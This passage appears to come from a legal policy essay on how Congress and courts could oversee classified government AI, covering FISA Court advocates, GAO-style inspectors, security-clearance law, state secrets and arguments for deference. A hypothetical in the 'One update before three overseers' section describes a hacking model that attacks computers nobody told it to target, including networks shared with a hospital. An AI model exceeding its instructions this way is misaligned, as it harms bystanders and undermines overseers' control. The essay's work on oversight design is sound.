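The FISA Court appoints an amicus in only a few cases a year, and the judge decides what the amicus may argue about. A court that reviewed classified AI could instead have a permanent office, with security clearances and its own testers, that is required to argue against every request above a set level of risk.

Suppose an agency wants to use a model to pick out suspicious messages and tells the judge that the model is right 95 percent of the time. The opponent reads the test files and finds that every test message was in English or Arabic, but the agency also plans to use the model on messages in Pashto. A judge who saw only the agency's summary would have had little reason to ask about Pashto. The opponent must therefore see the same files as the government's lawyers, or she would miss omissions like those in the Carter Page applications.

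A permanent opponent might lose the judges' attention by objecting to everything. The judges would have to learn which of her objections to take seriously, as they do with any lawyer. She might also become friendly with the agency lawyers she meets every week, though fixed terms would help with that.

It's less certain that an official opponent could appeal. Federal courts normally hear an appeal only from someone the decision has harmed, and the opponent loses nothing of her own when a judge approves a request. Congress could instead require the judge to refer a legal question to a higher court whenever the opponent asked. This would probably be legally safer, because the case would still concern the government's own request, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on such an arrangement.

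### The power to stop a system

A bill described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Board could only give advice, but an AI overseer with the power to stop a system might not use it. The FISA Court had the power to refuse, and Judge Walton still let the phone-records program continue in 2009.

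Refusing an AI update is less drastic, because the agency can keep using the earlier version. An overseer can also allow the new model for one task but not another, or require that a person approve each action it takes. With these choices, it would probably use its power more often. It would still have to be careful, since the old version may have a security flaw that the update fixes.

An overseer with more power to stop the government is legally easier for the President to dismiss, because stopping an agency's program looks much more like executive power than giving advice does. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the members of an executive commission with that power from removal. The proposed regulators in the Commerce Department or a new Department of AI could block a company's model, but they would answer to the President and be unlikely to stop a secret program he wanted.

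Congress could give the decision to federal judges, whom the President can't dismiss, or it could put the overseer in the legislative branch. The best precedent for the second option is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can't be fired by the President. If the post is vacant, a deputy runs the office, so nobody can stop its work by denying it a quorum.

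A GAO-style inspector could examine and report but not give orders. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that because Congress can remove GAO's head, he may not exercise executive power, which in that case meant determining spending cuts. GAO's access to secret programs is also limited. It can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence, and, as Hickok notes, the June 2026 order on classified AI tests gives it no role. Congress could change both limits by law.

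Congress could also give the inspectors' report more weight by making agencies wait for it. A law could bar an agency from using a new model for certain dangerous tasks until 30 days after it gave the inspectors its test results. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down laws that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision, but it distinguished them from laws that make the executive report its plans and wait. During the 30 days Congress could pass a law blocking the planned use, although the President could veto it.

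### Publishing what the overseer finds

The FISA Court's ruling of March 2026 is still secret partly because the government faced no penalty for missing the deadline. For AI, Congress could choose a penalty mild enough that it might be applied. If no public summary of a finding appeared within 90 days, the agency would have to return to the previous version of the model for that task, but the surveillance or defense program would continue.

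An agency could still meet the deadline by publishing a useless summary, such as one saying only that the overseer had a concern about "certain functions." The overseer should therefore write the summary itself and leave out operational details from the start, though it would still need the executive's agreement on what was classified. The Just Security proposal would require the AI authority to ask for declassification, because the Board drew criticism, including from one of its members, for not seeking to declassify its report on the NSA's XKEYSCORE tool.

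The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), which advises on releasing government secrets, told Congress that it spent part of 2025 on using AI to help with declassification. Faster review would help with a backlog, but not when officials don't want to publish. In that case, the Senate can vote under a 1976 resolution to release classified information held by its intelligence committee, even if the President objects. An inspector who worked for Congress could give the committee something specific to release.

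### The President's control over clearances

An overseer whom the President can't dismiss may still lose access to the secrets she is supposed to examine. The leading case concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because he had a criminal record and hadn't disclosed some of his convictions, and he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints.

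In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the appeals board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that an "outside nonexpert body" can't reasonably judge a prediction about whom to trust with secrets. He derived the President's control of such information mainly from the President's constitutional role as commander in chief.

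But Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back in these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a Law Library of Congress study, Fisher (2009) pointed out that the case was originally about what a statute meant, although officials often cite it as proof of much broader presidential powers. The D.C. Circuit has applied *Egan* broadly. In *Lee v. Garland*, Katsas wrote for the court that an FBI employee who lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests couldn't sue over it, even though he alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech.

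The limits of this power are now before the same court. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers, including one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. They did so without the notice, hearing or appeal that their rules normally require. That December, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). He held that courts can't review whether a person deserves a clearance but can review how the government took it away. He left the agencies free to revoke Zaid's clearance again for other reasons if they followed their ordinary procedures.

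When the D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao asked what would happen if a President first repealed those procedures and then made an individual decision, Law & Crime reported. The protection is fragile if it depends on executive orders, because a President can rewrite them. In a related case argued that day, the government's lawyer said that courts couldn't intervene even if a President revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a member of the other party. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and changes to the law, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. The appeals court apparently hadn't ruled by November 19, when *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reported that a lawyer for the firms thought a divided decision might send the dispute to the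 Supreme Court.

*Egan* mainly weakens an AI overseer's plan to rely on its own technical staff. The lead tester could lose her clearance in the middle of a review. If the President revoked it with a one-page order, a judge who agreed with Ali might restore it. If the agency gave her notice and a hearing and then cited a foreign relative, a judge probably wouldn't ask whether that was the real reason. Either way, she could be kept off the review for months while the agency put the model into use.

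Congress could pass a law allowing the overseer's staff to lose their clearances only for listed security reasons, and letting them keep their access during an appeal unless a judge finds an immediate danger. The government would probably argue that this law invaded the President's constitutional power, even though its own lawyer had named new legislation as a remedy. In a brief supporting Zaid, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argues that the President's power over clearances is not absolute, because Congress has legislated about them before. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

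Congress can also leave the most important decisions to people who don't need clearances. Federal judges and members of Congress can see secrets because of the offices they hold, so an agency can't shut them out by revoking a clearance. This makes a court harder to shut out than an inspection office. But their staff and experts do need clearances, and a judge without technical experts would again have to rely on the agency's account.

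### State secrets and the limits of a lawsuit

People harmed by a classified AI system might want to use an overseer's findings in court, but the state secrets privilege would often stop them. This privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians killed in the crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the government withhold the report without reading it first to check the government's claim. The report, which became public about half a century later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and very little about the equipment.

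Congress can let a judge examine such evidence in private, but it has to be explicit. FISA has such a procedure for surveillance evidence, but the Supreme Court held in 2022 that it doesn't displace the state secrets privilege, because Congress had not clearly said it would. Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that secrecy keeps AI training data and decision-making processes from both plaintiffs and independent auditors. The privilege mainly weakens oversight designs that depend on private lawsuits to enforce the overseer's findings. It doesn't stop an overseer from reading this material under its own statute.

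The Constitution also limits federal judges to actual "cases" and "controversies." They don't give general advice, and they usually won't hear a case from someone who can't show that the government's action has harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The victims of a secret AI system would often have the same difficulty.

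Congress therefore can't simply ask a court whether a model is too dangerous to use. The FISA Court's work is easier to defend because it resembles approving search warrants, which judges have long done after hearing only one side. A judge could apply similar reasoning to a model that searches Americans' messages, but reviewing a model that plans air strikes abroad is much further from what judges traditionally do.

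An inspector who worked for Congress might not be able to go to court either. In 2002 GAO sued for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Judge John Bates, who later confronted the NSA over its upstream collection, dismissed the case because GAO's head had not suffered the kind of harm that a court could address. Congress would do better to let the agency use a model only if it hands over the records.

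### One update before three overseers

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a commercial model to sort messages collected under Section 702 and to help it break into the computers of foreign hackers and terrorist groups. On March 1 the company delivers an update. By March 10 classified tests show that the new version is much better at breaking in, but that in 6 of 200 simulated operations it attacked computers nobody had told it to attack. The agency wants to start using the update on April 1.

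The present Board, with one member, might never hear about the update, because no rule requires the agency to announce it. If its staff learned of it, they could ask for the test results on the counterterrorism work, but not if the operations counted as covert action. They have few means of repeating the tests and can't open a new review while the Board lacks a quorum. Even a full Board working as fast as it did on the phone records wouldn't finish until October.

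The FISA Court has no authority over hacking foreigners abroad. It could object to the way the model sorts Section 702 messages, but only if the government told it about the update. Government lawyers might regard the update as routine maintenance and mention it at the next yearly review, or not at all. They would have even less reason to mention the attacks on the wrong computers, since those happened in tests of a different task. If the judge learned of them, he could appoint a technical expert as amicus and refuse to approve the rules for sorting messages. The government could keep collecting messages while it fixed the rules.

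The strongest lawful design would combine several of the parts described above. A GAO-style inspection office would receive the model and its logs automatically. A special court, with a permanent advocate to argue against the government, would rule on uses that affect Americans' messages. The agency would have to wait 30 days after handing over its test results before any dangerous use abroad, unless the President signed a written emergency exception and told the intelligence committees.

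The inspectors run another 1,000 simulated operations and count 34 attacks on the wrong computers, a rate close to the agency's. Nearly all happened when the target shared a network with other organizations, such as a hospital. On March 20 the inspectors send a classified report to the agency and the intelligence committees, recommending that a person approve each move to a new computer. The opponent cites the report in court and asks whether the model also exceeds its instructions when it sorts messages.

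| | Present Board | Present FISA Court | Strongest lawful design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the update | If someone tells the staff | If the government mentions it | March 1, automatically |
| Checks the test results | Might read them, but has few means to repeat them | Relies mainly on the government's account | Repeats them by March 20 |
| Can stop the sorting of messages | No | Yes | Yes, through a judge |
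| Can stop the hacking abroad | No | No | Can delay it until April 9 |
| Public learns of the problem | If a staff report appears and the agency clears it | If the government publishes an opinion | From a summary due by June 18 |

The agency loses eight days on the hacking and may have to keep using the old version to sort messages. If the President still wants to use the new version abroad after April 9, only Congress can forbid it, either by passing a law over his likely veto or by refusing to fund the program. The inspectors could also lose their clearances before March 20. The best lawful overseer would therefore be much better at finding the problem than at stopping a determined President.

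### When a program is lawful but unwise

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had led the civil-rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, would probably have found the court the least interesting part of this design. In a 2015 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, she argued that oversight of the NSA had come to consist mostly of legal rules, lawyers and limited supervision by a court. She called this "intelligence legalism." In her view, it had real benefits, but officials who had established that a program was legal tended to neglect the larger question of whether it was a good idea.

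The phone-records program supports her argument. Lawyers and judges spent years on the rules for searching the records before the Board tested whether the records were worth collecting. An overseer with a broad mandate can ask questions that a court can't, such as whether a program is worth running.

Her argument applies even more strongly to AI, because courts have so little specific law to apply. No statute limits how often a hacking model may attack the wrong computer. A judge who asks only whether the agency followed its procedures might approve a model with a well-documented 3 percent failure rate. The inspection office should therefore have an explicit duty to judge whether a system is worth its risks. Critics could object that elected officials should make such choices, but they still would if the office only reported its judgment to them.

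### The case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, defended deference in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argued that governments have to trade some liberty for security in an emergency, and that there is no good reason to expect judges to make that trade better than the executive, which has more information and can act faster. A judge who delays a useful measure to protect one person's privacy may let another person die.

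This is a strong argument against making an agency wait 30 days during an attack, which is why the design above needs its emergency exception. It is less persuasive about tests done before anyone uses a model, because there is often time for those and officials don't necessarily understand a new model better than independent testers do. Posner and Vermeule's comparison also assumes that outsiders know much less than the executive. An overseer with the logs and a copy of the model would narrow that gap.

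Even when the executive knows more than its overseers, it can be wrong, as the Board found when it checked the successes claimed for the phone records program. If judges had asked for such a check in 2009, the program might have ended years earlier, without any harm to security that the Board could identify.

### Rivalry with China

The most common argument against any strong AI overseer is that China will keep developing AI regardless. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports critics' warning that slowing American development could make the country less competitive. For secret programs, the more specific concern is that if the Chinese military gets a better hacking model in April, American agencies may need theirs in April too.

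If an agency replaces its model every four months, a 30-day wait for review uses up about a quarter of each model's useful life. A cleared AI review body should therefore keep the wait as short as its tests allow, perhaps a week for a minor update. The overseer would also give Chinese spies another target, since its offices would hold copies of secret models and logs of secret operations. The overseer might do better to test the models on the agencies' own computers.

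But an independent inspector could also help the United States compete. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model files. If so, an agency that rushes a model into use without checking its security may be helping China. Inspectors who look for unreliable behavior can also look for weak security.

Schlanger's argument holds up better under competition with China than purely legal oversight does. Whether a few weeks' lead is worth a 3 percent chance of attacking the wrong computer is a policy question, and a lawyer who certifies that the operation is legal has not answered it. Competition makes the question more urgent, which is a reason to have someone who can answer it quickly.

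Posner and Vermeule's case for deference to the executive was about emergencies, in which the danger is acute and ordinary rules can return afterwards. Competition with China over AI could last for decades. This rivalry seems to strengthen their case the most, since speed and secrecy are the executive's main advantages. But if it justified deference for as long as it lasted, officials could use the same argument for every new model, and no one outside the executive might ever check whether it was true.
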